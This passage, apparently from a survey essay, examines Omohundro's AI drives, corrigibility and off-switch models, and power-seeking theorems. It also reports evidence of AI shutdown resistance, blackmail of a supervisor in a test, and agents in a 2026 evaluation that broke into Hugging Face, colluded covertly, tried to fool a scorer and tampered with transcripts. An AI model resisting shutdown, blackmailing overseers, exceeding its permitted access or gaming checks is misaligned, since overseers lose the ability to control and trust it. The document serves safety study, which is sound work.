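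Goal design changes $V$. With only 10 games left to win, the robot expects to win 7 if it does nothing and at most 5 if it attacks the switch, so it never attacks. But when $V$ is large, the time the attack takes hardly matters. With 10,000 games ahead, the threshold is about 0.70, and adding more games can't lower it below $1 - q$, which is 0.7. Making the bypass slow therefore does little to deter a robot with a long future, so the defense has to make the bypass likely to fail.

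The threat of scrapping the robot also weakens as shutdown becomes more likely, so operators can't rely on it when they most need the switch. At $q = 0.9$, the threshold drops to about 0.11. If the robot is certain that the operators are about to shut it down, any chance of success is worth taking, because if it fails it loses only what it was going to lose anyway.

A switch that resists tampering gives much stronger protection if it also reports attempts. If nobody notices a failed attempt, the robot loses only five games' worth of time and still faces the original 30% risk. A success rate of about 0.12 is then enough to make the first attempt worthwhile, and the robot may be able to try again.

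These thresholds apply to the robot's own estimate of $p$. A robot that overrates its chances will attack a switch it can't disable and may do damage in the attempt.

### Conflict or cooperation

The same comparison applies to larger conflicts. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, argued that the drives are less threatening in an AI that could plausibly, but not confidently, threaten humanity than in a very powerful one. The weaker AI is less likely to win a conflict, and this also gives it less motive to start one. What matters is how much it expects from cooperation compared with successful aggression and with failure. If those are worth $C$, $S$ and $F$ to it, with success worth the most, it gains by attacking only when

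$$p > \frac{C-F}{S-F}$$

In the chess example, $C$ is 70, $S$ is 95 and $F$ is 0.

Shulman suggested that if nobody can build robustly safe AI, people might still reduce the risk by building systems whose demands for resources are easy to satisfy. Suppose a modest share of resources gives an AI 99% of the utility it would get from controlling everything, and a failed takeover gives it nothing. Attempting a takeover is then worthwhile for the AI only if its chance of success is above 99%. If its utility instead grows in proportion to its resources, and it has 1% of the total, the chance only has to be above 1%.

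Shulman also suggested that people credibly commit to making cooperation more worthwhile. For example, the chess robot's operators might promise to store it after a shutdown and switch it on again later. If the robot expects to win 90 of its 100 games with such an interruption, leaving the switch alone is worth $70 + 0.3 \times 90 = 97$ wins, more than the 95 it would get from a perfect bypass. But the robot has to believe the promise, and an AI that is nearly certain to win a conflict will cooperate only if cooperation already gives it nearly everything it wants.

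### Making the machine indifferent to its switch

Designers could also put the compensation in the utility function, where it doesn't depend on a promise. Armstrong proposed this in 2010 under the name *utility indifference*. Take some event $X$ that triggers the AI's destruction. For any history up to that point, let $U(E_1)$ be the average utility of the futures in which the trigger fires and $U(E_0)$ the average utility of those in which it doesn't. In every future $\omega$ where the trigger fires, the original utility $u$ becomes

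$$v(\omega) = u(\omega) - U(E_1) + U(E_0)$$

The adjustment adds 100 wins' worth of utility to every future in which the chess robot is off. The robot now scores 100 whether it is on or off, so a bypass that takes five games would only lower its score.

Armstrong didn't expect this to make an AI cooperative. An indifferent AI that decided to defect would probably leave the explosives alone, because disarming them would complicate its plan, so people could still blow it up. He preferred a trigger whose probability the AI can't change, such as a quantum measurement. If the AI worked out in advance that the trigger was certain to fire, there would be no other futures to average, and the calculation would divide zero by zero. He also warned that a self-improving AI might not keep the adjustment, or might undermine it by raising the value of defection in futures where the trigger never fires.

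Armstrong was also one of the researchers behind *Corrigibility*, which examined the idea in a model with three steps. The agent acts, the programmers press the shutdown button or don't, and the agent acts again. Soares and colleagues call an agent *corrigible* if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a correction, despite the usual incentives to resist. They wanted a utility function under which the agent

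- shuts down when someone presses the button,
- doesn't try to prevent the press,
- doesn't try to cause the press,
- builds other agents only if they obey the button too, and
- otherwise pursues its normal goal.

A fixed reward for shutting down has to be close to the value of carrying on. Suppose the chess robot counts a shutdown as worth 80 wins and can give up five games for a perfect bypass. Leaving the button alone is worth $70 + 0.3 \times 80 = 94$, so the robot chooses the bypass and gets 95. If shutdown counts as 120 wins, leaving the button alone is worth 106, and the robot does better by getting someone to press it. Soares and colleagues proved general versions of both results. They warned that if the reward is too large and the agent can't press the button itself, it might deliberately cause harm so that its programmers would shut it down.

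Even a well-chosen reward goes out of date. An agent that is indifferent today may win the lottery tomorrow and then have more to lose from a shutdown. So they used a version of Armstrong's adjustment that depends on the agent's action $a$. With $U_N$ for the normal utility function and $U_S$ for the one that rewards shutdown, the agent adds to $U_S$ the term

$$f(a) = E[U_N \mid \text{no press}; a] - E[U_S \mid \text{press}; a]$$

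With this term, the agent shuts down when someone presses the button, and it won't give up anything, however small, to make a press more or less likely.

However, the agent won't give up anything, however small, to make its creations obey the button. In one example, the agent writes software to run heavy machinery on a building site. If making the machines stop on command takes any extra effort, the agent leaves that feature out, because the adjustment compensates it in advance for whatever goes wrong after the button is pressed.

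Another failure occurs because the agent evaluates its actions by assuming that nothing will press the button. Suppose it gets 10 units of utility if a fair coin lands heads and none if it lands tails. If it only watches the coin, it expects 5. But it can also build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. If nothing presses the button, the coin must have landed heads, so the agent values building the arm at 10. But the arm only makes the agent shut down after tails, and the chance of heads is still one half. An agent that can't reach its own button might commit itself to destructive acts after any bad outcome, so that people would press the button.

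Later work also found problems with indifference. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) examined a naive version in which shutdown gives the system whatever reward it would otherwise expect from the moment it reaches the button. The system can still gain by avoiding that moment, or by turning itself into an agent without a button. *Human Control* (2023) proved that indifference gives a weak guarantee of obedience, provided, among other conditions, that the agent is still able to obey no matter what it did earlier. An agent that has built disobedient machines may no longer meet that condition.

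*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) contains a broader negative result about agents that maximize the discounted sum of a single reward. It considers a class of decision problems where these agents can shut down or permanently replace their own rewards with a larger constant. No single reward function meets all five requirements in every problem in that class, though a particular machine in a restricted setting might still meet them.

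*Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) proposes making shutdown the machine's goal. If such a machine found a way to escape human control, it should switch itself off, which would also warn people about what it can do. *Corrigibility* objects that the machine would manipulate people into shutting it down, but *Shutdown-seeking AI* considers this problem less serious than it looks. That depends largely on whether the machine can switch itself off, because if it can, it has no need to manipulate anyone.

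### The off-switch game

The agents in these models know what they value, and they learn nothing about it from a press of the button. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) instead modeled a robot that tries to maximize a human's utility but doesn't know exactly what the human's utility function is. The robot is considering an action worth $U_a$ to the human. It can bypass the switch and act at once, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

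A rational human switches the robot off exactly when $U_a$ is negative. The robot's gain from waiting, compared with its best alternative, is therefore

$$\Delta = E[\max(U_a, 0)] - \max(E[U_a], 0)$$

The robot's expected gain from waiting for the human's decision, rather than acting at once, can't be negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could either help or harm. Suppose the action has an 80% chance of being worth 10 and a 20% chance of being worth −20. Acting at once is worth $0.8 \times 10 - 0.2 \times 20 = 4$ on average. Waiting is worth 8, because the human blocks the action in the bad cases, so the robot has a reason to protect its off switch.

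The result depends on how well the human decides. If the human makes the wrong choice with probability $e$, waiting is worth $8(1 - e) - 4e = 8 - 12e$, so waiting is better than acting at once only if the human errs less than a third of the time. Suppose instead that the robot is certain the action is worth 10. A human who errs one time in ten reduces the value of waiting to 9, and the switch becomes an obstacle again. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave the example of an autonomous car that is driving a toddler to preschool alone and shouldn't give the child an off switch.

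So the robot has less reason to wait as it becomes surer of what people want. But a robot that is too uncertain defers so often that it is of little use, as *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) explains. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the robot estimates a human's utilities from what the human communicates. If the human is not fully rational, a robot with no uncertainty will disable its switch. Uncertainty is necessary for the robot to leave the switch alone, but the toddler example shows that it isn't always sufficient.

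The robot also has to be uncertain about the right thing. A year earlier, Soares and colleagues had described a machine whose goal is to maximize people's internal satisfaction, but which doesn't know what produces it. The machine would be open to learning whether opiates or stimulants work better, but it would resist anyone who tried to switch it off to stop it drugging people, because it isn't uncertain about the goal its programmers mistakenly gave it. The off-switch game avoids this problem by assuming that the robot's goal is the human's utility, which designers find hard to specify.

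### Agents with no preference about how long they run

Thornley proposes changing the agent's preferences instead of its beliefs about people. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, sets out one of Thornley's theorems, which concerns an agent that can press its shutdown button, leave it alone or make a press less likely. Given six assumptions about its preferences and planning, the agent will reliably work to prevent a press if it prefers the outcome it expects with the button unpressed to the one it expects after a press. If it has the opposite preference, it will press the button. It will leave the button alone only if it has no preference either way.

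Thornley therefore proposes agents that have preferences only between histories of the same length. A chess robot of this kind would prefer 60 wins in ten weeks to 50 wins in ten weeks, but would have no preference between 60 wins in ten weeks and 10 wins in two. Carissa Cullen, Thornley and colleagues trained agents toward this pattern in small grid worlds, where an agent collects coins and can step on a button that makes the game last longer. They scored each agent on how evenly it chose among the possible lengths:

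$$\text{Neutrality} = -\sum_{l} P(l) \log_2 P(l)$$

With two possible lengths, an agent that chooses them equally often scores 1, and one that always chooses the same length scores 0. A second score measures the share of the available coins that the agent collected, given the length it had chosen. The trained agents came close to the maximum on both scores.

Thorstad objects that the training reduces performance. In one of his examples, the game lasts two steps, or five if the agent presses a button, and the longer game offers more coins. An ordinary agent learns to press the button, but a neutral agent chooses the short game half the time, even if the long one offers a thousand times as many coins. The training is partly meant to have this effect, since an agent that extends its run whenever enough coins are at stake would also resist being unplugged if staying on let it play enough chess.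 But Thorstad's objection matters for machines that people want to keep themselves running, such as a delivery robot that has to recharge before its battery runs out.

Thorstad also doubts that agents will resist shutdown as widely as Omohundro's argument suggests. An agent may have many goals, including respect for what people want, so survival may serve one goal without serving them all together. He compares such an agent to his dog, which wants to eat disgusting things but drops them when told to. A request to shut down is also evidence that carrying on could be disastrous. In his view, neither the theorems nor the tests in which some language models have circumvented a shutdown script show that agents would ignore an urgent request to stop before a catastrophe.

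This is a fair limit on Omohundro's conclusion. The chess robot resists because its goal gives no weight to people's wishes, and a goal that included them could change the result. But that weight, like the penalty for guarding the plug, has to exceed what the robot could gain by resisting, which is 25 expected wins for a perfect bypass in the example above.

### What Omohundro recommended

Omohundro's answer in 2008 was to design the goals well. He wrote in the paper's abstract that it ends by discussing how to use its insights to build technology that leads to a positive future. In the talk, he accepted that the systems would improve themselves and called for including human values along with intelligence.

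By 2013 Omohundro had added law enforcement to his remedy. He compared the chess robot to a human sociopath fixated on chess, and noted that laws usually keep human sociopaths from causing harm. He recommended building systems with cooperative goals and creating a similar legal structure for them. The legal structure, like the fear of the police that makes the robot buy its computers, works only on machines weaker than the people enforcing the law.

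In 2016 Omohundro called for a rigorous science of goal-driven systems and an engineering discipline for designing safe goals. He had seen no evidence that aligning goals with human values was extremely hard, but he observed that simple proposals tend to produce the same behavior in a more complicated form. The agent that builds an arm to press its own button is an example.

Soares and colleagues wanted designers to remove a system's incentive to resist its creators, and thought it unwise to build one that has this incentive but can't act on it. That is good advice for designers, but it doesn't protect people from a machine whose builders ignored it or made a mistake. People can still try to make safety mechanisms harder for such a machine to bypass.

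## What theorems and experiments show about the drives

Omohundro argued for the drives with an imagined robot and informal decision theory. Other researchers have since proved theorems about simplified agents, and they can now test his argument on real systems, using language models that can operate computers. The theorems support parts of his argument under strong assumptions. The experiments are harder to interpret, because a model can keep running after a shutdown notice for reasons that have little to do with protecting itself.

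### Taking resources from places the agent doesn't care about

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, used a mathematical model to test whether a machine with no interest in humans would leave them alone, as some people expect. They also answered the objection that nobody can predict what a superintelligent machine will do. Someone playing a very strong chess program can't predict its next move but can predict that it will win. Similarly, they thought, people could predict that a capable agent would gather resources, even if they couldn't predict how.

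Their model universe consists of separate regions. At each time step the agent chooses an action in every region, and an action may need resources and may produce new ones. A resource can be energy or matter, or a technology that makes other actions possible. The agent's utility is the sum of the values it gives to the final state $s_i$ of each region:

$$U(s) = \sum_i U_i(s_i)$$

The agent is indifferent to region $i$ if $U_i$ is the same whatever happens there. Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a course of action a "cheap lunch" if it may need resources at first but eventually recovers them and produces extra. Building solar panels is an example, because they eventually return more energy than it took to make them.

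Let $u$ be the most utility the agent can achieve in all the other regions without any resources from region $i$. If a cheap lunch in region $i$ would supply the resources for a plan elsewhere that is worth more than $u$, then every optimal strategy takes resources from region $i$, even though the agent is indifferent to what happens there. This is because a strategy that takes nothing from region $i$ achieves at most $u$ elsewhere, and region $i$ contributes the same utility either way, so the strategy that includes the cheap lunch must be better.

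The result still holds if the agent cares about the region a little. Let $\Delta u_i$ be the difference in utility between the best and worst states of region $i$, and let $b$ be the plan that the extra resources make possible. The agent takes the resources whenever

$$U(b) > u + \Delta u_i$$

Suppose the chess robot can win 5,000 games on its own power supply and 5,600 if it covers a nearby park with solar panels (these figures are invented). If the state of the park is worth at most 500 wins to the robot, it will take the park. If the state of the park could be worth 700 wins, the theorem no longer guarantees this.

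Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrated the theorem with a toy world in which each region is a row of bits. The agent can burn a bit, which destroys it and produces one unit of energy, and can spend that unit to flip another bit between 0 and 1. Its goal is to have as many 1s as possible, with some regions weighted more heavily than others. If people live in a region with zero weight, and the other regions have enough 0s to flip, the agent burns every bit there, or all but one. If their region has a positive weight, the agent turns some of its bits into 1s and burns the rest, leaving at most one 0. People who wanted a particular pattern of 0s and 1s would lose it in both cases.

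The physicist Frank Tipler had argued that resources are so abundant that powerful machines would leave humanity alone. Benson-Tilsen and Soares replied that energy on Earth would still have value even if energy were plentiful elsewhere. They estimated that a square meter of land receives about ten million joules of sunlight a day, and that the living matter on it holds about a hundred million more. An agent would leave this energy alone only if taking it would use more resources than it gained. Other critics expected machines to trade with people. In the model, machines do so only while trade brings in more resources than force would.

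The model probably makes taking resources by force look too easy. In the simplest case, nobody in a region fights back, so the agent can take resources there without any lasting loss. A robot that expects the police to unplug it for stealing a computer has no such opportunity. The model also assumes that the agent can find the best strategy, however much computation this takes. The agent stands outside its universe, so nobody can switch it off unless the modeler adds a special state in which it can no longer act. The theorem therefore supports the drive to gather resources much more directly than the drive for self-protection.

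### Keeping options open

In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), Alexander Turner and colleagues started from the environment rather than the goal, and asked which actions would be best for most of the goals an agent could have. They modeled the environment as a *Markov decision process*, a set of states, each with a reward, and actions that move the agent between states. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and an optimal policy yields the most reward over time.

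In a small decision tree that illustrates the main idea, an agent can let its operators switch it off, which leads to outcome A, or it can stay on and later choose between B and C. There are six ways to rank the three outcomes without ties. A comes first in two, and B or C comes first in the other four. If all six rankings are equally likely, staying on is optimal with probability 2/3. If staying on led to ten outcomes instead of two, the probability would be 10/11.

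The argument also works without assuming that all rankings are equally likely. For any set of rewards that makes A the best outcome, swapping the rewards of A and B gives a set that favors staying on, and so does swapping those of A and C. A probability distribution over goals can still favor shutdown. But if the rewards are shuffled among the three outcomes in every possible way, most of the resulting distributions favor staying on at least as much as shutting down.

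Turner and colleagues define the *power* of a state, roughly, as the best value the agent could achieve from there, averaged over many possible goals. If every outcome's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, a state that leads to a single outcome has power 1/2. With two outcomes to choose from, the power is 2/3, and with three it is 3/4.

An appendix to *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* shows that the action leading to more power isn't always more likely to be optimal, because it can be a detour. Suppose one road leads to a junction with roads to three towns, and a second road reaches two of those towns slightly sooner. The junction has more power, 3/4 against 2/3. But a slightly impatient traveler takes the first road only if the third town is the best, which happens about one time in three.

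Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the power-seeking results to policies that are slightly less than optimal. This makes the results somewhat more relevant to real machines, which are never perfect. But they still depend on how the modeler divides the world into outcomes. In the tree above, turning off leads to one outcome and staying on leads to two, B and C. If the modeler treats B and C as a single outcome, the advantage of staying on disappears.

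### Weaker tendencies

The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed Omohundro's list of drives into the *instrumental convergence* thesis, which holds that certain means are useful for a wide range of final goals. In *Instrumental divergence*, Gallow (2024) examined the thesis by asking what rational agents with randomly selected desires would tend to choose. He found that they would be biased toward leaving less to chance, keeping their present desires, and leaving themselves more choices later. He thought these biases gave at best weak support to Bostrom's conclusion that superintelligence would probably end in catastrophe.

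The bias that randomly chosen goals create against chance can be quite small. Suppose an agent has three options. Two each lead to a different known outcome, and the third is a coin toss between two other outcomes. The agent values each outcome at a random number between 0 and 1. The coin toss is worth the average of two such numbers, so its value is seldom very high or very low. It is the best option about 29% of the time, compared with about 35% for each of the others.

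The philosophers Southan, Ward and Semler also dispute the bias toward keeping one's goals, arguing in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve them. Their argument matters less for the chess robot, which judges a new goal by its present one and so resists the change whether or not rationality requires it to. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, questions whether existing accounts of what it means to "promote" a goal can support the dangerous versions of the instrumental convergence thesis.

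### From theorems to trained systems

All of these results start with a goal that someone has written down or with goals chosen at random. A language model instead learns any goals it has through training on text and then on rewards, and its developers can't simply look up what those goals are. A theorem about optimal policies doesn't show that training will produce a near-optimal policy, or that the learned goals will resemble a random sample.

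In 2023, Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar tried to include training in a theorem, which Thorstad explains in his paper on the shutdown problem. They assume that training determines what an agent does only in the states it visited during training. Many reward functions are consistent with that behavior, and they also assume that the agent is equally likely to have learned any of them. They then consider what happens when the agent reaches an unfamiliar state where it can either shut down or move on to other unfamiliar states.

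Krakovna and Kramar take a learned reward function that favors shutdown and swap its reward for being shut down with its reward for another state that the agent can keep returning to. The new function is just as consistent with the training, because the agent visited neither state during training. But under it, an agent that gives enough weight to the distant future no longer shuts down. If there are nine such states to swap with, at most about one in ten of the possible reward functions favors shutdown.

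Thorstad rejects the assumption that all these reward functions are equally likely. He argues that a system that has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes probably won't steal an unattended albino snake either, even if it has never met one, because it has learned something about theft. It could also learn something general about shutdown requests. Thorstad does agree that developers could improve safety by including many such requests in training. Without them, the theorem doesn't determine what a particular model will do, so the model has to be tested.

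### Shutdown tests on language models

Palisade Research, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous behavior, ran a large shutdown test on thirteen leading models. Thorstad summarizes it from a 2026 paper by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues. Each model worked through a series of math problems, requesting them one at a time. Partway through, it learned that its next request would run a script to shut it down. The researchers counted a run as resistance if the model still managed to answer later problems. The three most capable models in the test, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted 88% to 95% of the time.

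These models had instructions to solve the problems but none to allow the shutdown. So their behavior fits Omohundro's one-sentence argument, since a model that is off can't solve the remaining problems. But a model would also do this if it thought the user wanted the problems solved and saw the script as a nuisance.

Schlatter and colleagues tried clearer instructions. When the user's message told the models to comply with shutdown requests, resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 to allow the shutdown even if it interrupted the current task lowered the rate to 67%. It fell to 2% only when the instructions gave shutdown priority over every other instruction.

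Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replied in 2025 with further tests on three leading models. According to Thorstad, resistance disappeared when the researchers strengthened the shutdown instructions and explained that a model could comply by requesting the next task. It also disappeared when they told the models that the shutdown was happening so that they could be wiped out and replaced with a more capable system.

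If the models were protecting themselves, that explanation should have made them resist more strongly, because permanent deletion threatens a larger $V$ than an interruption does in the condition $qV > c$ from the chess example. A machine that wants the problems solved, and doesn't mind which machine solves them, might instead accept a better successor. Unclear instructions therefore seem to explain much of what Palisade found.

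Thorstad goes further and thinks that most of the results for the other twelve models could count as evidence against widespread resistance. He points out that Palisade studied a single task, in which continuing to work did no significant harm. His argument is reasonable about the drives but less reassuring about off switches, because someone who needs to stop a machine in a hurry may not have time to find unambiguous wording.

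Thorstad also describes a test from Anthropic's 2025 research on *agentic misalignment*, meaning harmful behavior by models that act on their own in pursuit of a task. Claude 4 could infer from fictional emails that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. It threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor canceled the shutdown.

The blackmail looks more like Omohundro's robot turning from the socket to the roboticist, and it is harder to explain as a misunderstanding, since nobody had asked the model for blackmail. But the researchers had put a secret and a deadline into the same set of emails, as a thriller writer might. Language models learn from a great many stories, so this one may have been continuing a familiar plot instead of working out how to survive. We can't tell from the threat alone which explanation is right. Thorstad notes that everyone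 involved regards the existing tests of shutdown resistance as highly limited.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

A much larger case occurred in July 2026, though nobody had designed it as a test of the drives. AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI described the incident in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published a *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and studied about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning.

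The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit flaws in software. Each agent had to obtain a secret string from a target program by using one particular flaw. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. About 30% to 40% of the tasks were unintentionally impossible.

On 8 July some agents found that they could leave messages for one another through a shared internal service, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. They also gained access to the internet without permission. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the secret strings without exploiting the flaws in their tasks. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and expected a scorer to check how they had obtained each string. OpenAI wasn't running such a check, and according to METR, the agents could have had perfect scores just by submitting the strings.

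The agents organized research projects to deceive or tamper with the scorer they imagined. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI reports that between 11 and 13 July they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's data-processing workers and downloaded four private code repositories. About 95% of the agents involved used a research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release, and the others used GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model.

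OpenAI had received earlier signs of trouble. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents in a previous run of the test. On-call staff connected the activity to an improvised message board but advised that there was no need to stop the run. An off switch existed, but the people who could have used it didn't recognize how serious the situation was.

Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents had been looking for the test's answers in Hugging Face's datasets. METR's investigation a month later found that they seemed more interested in how the scorer worked. METR used AI to classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and an agent could have several reasons.

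| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login credentials | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

About 60 of the agents were motivated mainly by the scorer, and about 30 by solutions or earlier attempts. These figures are rough because METR didn't have time to check the classifications in detail, and its AI analysts sometimes accepted the agents' point of view too readily. The agents' written reasoning may also not fully explain why they acted.

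### Comparison with the 2008 prediction

The incident most resembles Omohundro's warning that a capable system will treat barriers as problems to solve. No one had given the agents a goal hostile to Hugging Face. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee, told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The agents were trying to pass a test, and network restrictions, another company's security and the record of their own actions stood in the way. At least 20% of the agents METR studied showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, and about 7% did so on a small scale. In the cases METR examined, they were trying to fool an automated scorer, but people rely on the same transcripts to find out what agents have done.

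The agents' behavior also fits the resource acquisition drive well. They collected credentials and took over a machine that another company's customer was renting. They often shared what they found before anyone had a definite use for it. They also tried to be efficient, dividing the work into specialized tasks and complaining about duplicated effort. A coordinating agent sent out hundreds of assignments, and the recipients often delegated parts of the work to others.

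Some individual decisions look like Omohundro's expected-utility calculation. One agent had prepared an experiment that might reveal how to deceive the scorer. Shortly before submitting its work, it estimated that the trick would help in less than 5% of cases and that the risk might be above 20%, so it removed the experiment. Like the chess robot in the earlier examples, it judged that the attempt wasn't worth the risk.

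The agents' behavior fits Omohundro's self-protection drive much less well. Agents repeatedly volunteered for experiments that could crash their runs or make their tasks impossible, so that others could learn from the result. One agent told a volunteer to go ahead if it would accept "permadeath". Another agreed to end its run early when others urged it to, although it had a very large budget left. It reasoned that its utility might already be near zero, since it expected the scorer to reject its work.

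That last decision partly fits the theory. If an agent has no chance of passing, its $V$ is close to zero and it has little reason to keep running. But an agent that values only its own task has no reason to help strangers with theirs. The agent's behavior makes more sense if its goal somehow included the success of other agents, although OpenAI had given each agent a separate task. Omohundro expected copies of a system to be wary of relying on one another, but many of these agents trusted each other on very little evidence. Some introduced cryptographic signatures only after cases of mistaken identity.

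The incident provides little evidence about the other drives. OpenAI had started the tens of thousands of runs itself, so the number of agents doesn't reflect a drive to replicate. No one was trying to change the agents' goals, so the incident didn't test goal protection.

### Planning, habit or misunderstanding

METR's evidence strongly suggests that the agents had not misread their instructions. If they had, clearer wording might have prevented the attack, as it prevented most of the resistance in the shutdown tests. The instructions clearly limited each agent to one flaw in one program and warned that other methods would fail. One agent wrote that the user had authorized only the target server and not Hugging Face's infrastructure. METR looked for agents that had concluded the attack was a legitimate part of the task and found none. One agent called the activity malicious and refused to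 take part. Another avoided rebooting or deleting Hugging Face's machines on ethical grounds but kept using credentials it had no right to use. OpenAI describes the models' actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks".

Misunderstanding may have played a smaller part. After the agents found the message board, they received requests and assignments there, and some may have treated these as legitimate instructions. An OpenAI researcher told METR that the agents' training had included collaboration with other agents in some cases.

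Instrumental reasoning explains more, since the agents wrote at length about how one step might lead to another, and some changed course when a step stopped looking useful. One coordinator hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the programs in the test. The agents it sent to check found no connection, and it then seemed to lose interest in the attack. METR adds that the coordinator's transcript ends soon afterward, so it may have stopped for another reason.

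However, many agents had no clear idea of how breaking into Hugging Face would help them. They joined quickly, hoping to find something interesting to share. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% soon took part. A careful planner should be more selective, especially since many of these agents believed their own tasks were hopeless.

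Habits from training could explain this. OpenAI traces the message board to a training run in May, when an agent needed a file it couldn't reach and left a note asking other agents to upload it. Other agents in training received tasks that were impossible because files were missing, and some tried to get around the restrictions. The research model behind most of the July attack had trained while agents had unintended access to a message board and the internet. If breaking the rules sometimes led to a higher reward, training would have made agents more likely to break them in later tasks, whether or not doing so helped.

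METR didn't investigate how training produced the behavior. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has called for independent investigations into questions such as whether particular training runs reinforced the behavior. Researchers could also train a similar model without impossible tasks or unintended rewards for breaking out, then give it the same test. Or they could give the existing model tasks in which outside information is plainly useless. If it still looked for credentials, habit would be the better explanation.

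Habit and planning can also work together. Training rewards agents for results, so it can strengthen a general habit of looking for ways around obstacles, which a capable model can then apply to new ones. Omohundro expected the drives to arise somewhat differently, with the machine reasoning from its goal that an obstacle is worth removing. A trained agent may start working on the obstacle before it has found a reason to.

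If the behavior comes mainly from faulty training tasks, OpenAI can reduce it by repairing those tasks. If it comes from capable planning toward a score, it can return wherever breaking a rule looks like the easiest way to raise that score, so developers will need restrictions that hold even when an agent tries to get past them.

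## Limiting a system by mathematical proof

Omohundro doubted that people could hold back a self-improving system by adding one barrier after another. In the 2008 paper, he predicted "an arms race of measures and countermeasures", which a sufficiently capable system would be likely to win. His alternative is mathematical proof. If designers prove that no sequence of actions open to a program can break a limit, the limit will hold however intelligent the program is.

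Omohundro also wanted proof because people have to know that a system is safe before they release it. In *Formal Methods for AI Safety* (2015), he gave the example of an AI that learns human morality from rewards. Such an AI might be safe, but he couldn't see how anyone would become sure enough to deploy it responsibly. He added that any rigorously correct argument for safety is a mathematical proof.

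### The method and the first limits

Omohundro (2013), in *We can build safe systems using mathematical proof*, described the method. Designers first write a formal model of the hardware and programming environment, which specifies, for example, what each machine instruction does to the memory. They state the limits in the same formal language. Then they prove that, in the model, running the program never breaks them. If $R$ is the set of all states that the modeled machine can reach, whatever inputs it receives, and $L(s)$ means that the limits hold in state $s$, they have to prove

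$$\forall s \in R:\; L(s)$$

According to Omohundro's slides *Design principles for safe AGI* (2011), the system's creator proves the limits, so the result doesn't depend on the system's honesty. In principle, designers can limit any program this way, whatever its goal.

Omohundro hoped to eventually prove such limits for systems that act freely in the world. He thought early systems would need a severely restricted environment and suggested four limits for them. Each one prevents something a drive would otherwise lead the chess robot to do.

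| Limit | Drive it blocks | What the chess robot can no longer do |
|---|---|---|
| Run only on specified hardware | Replication | Copy itself onto other computers |
| Use only specified resources | Resource acquisition | Take extra memory or processor time |
| Shut down reliably in specified conditions | Self-protection | Block or delay a shutdown |
| Improve itself only in ways that preserve these limits | Self-improvement | Turn itself into a version without them |

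A fifth limit in the 2011 slides requires any computation that the program starts to obey the other four. With this limit, the program could not escape its restrictions through the separate agent or the interpreter that Omohundro had described in 2008, because both would have to stay within the same budget on the same hardware. As a general fallback, Omohundro suggested that a system shut itself down whenever its surroundings leave a narrow range, for example if the supply voltage is outside the values its designers modeled.

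The table leaves out two drives, efficiency and goal protection. Efficiency needs no separate limit, because a better search algorithm does no harm within a fixed budget. Goal protection has much less effect if the shutdown limit holds, because the roboticist can change the robot's goal while it is off.

A bigger gap is that these limits don't prevent a system from manipulating people. Omohundro had also warned in 2008 that a system might persuade or trick a human operator into removing its restrictions. A program can do that by displaying a message, without leaving its own hardware or exceeding its budget. Designers would have to limit what it can communicate, and a manipulative sentence is much harder to define than excessive memory use.

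### A proof that a program stays within budget

A small example shows what such a proof looks like. Suppose the chess robot may use at most $B$ units of computing time on a move. Its program keeps two numbers, *used*, which starts at 0, and *left*, which starts at $B$. Before it examines a position, it looks up the time $c$ this will take, which is never negative. If $c$ is greater than *left*, the program stops and plays the best move it has found. Otherwise it examines the position, adds $c$ to *used*, subtracts $c$ from *left*, and goes on to the next position.

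The limit is that *used* never exceeds $B$. Assuming that the limit holds before a pass through the loop isn't enough to prove that it holds afterward, because the assumption allows states that the program never reaches. For example, with a budget of 100, *used* could be 95 while *left* is 10. The program would then accept a position that uses 10, and *used* would rise to 105.

The proof needs a stronger statement, called an *invariant*, that is true at the start and stays true on every pass:

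$$\text{used} + \text{left} = B \quad\text{and}\quad \text{left} \ge 0$$

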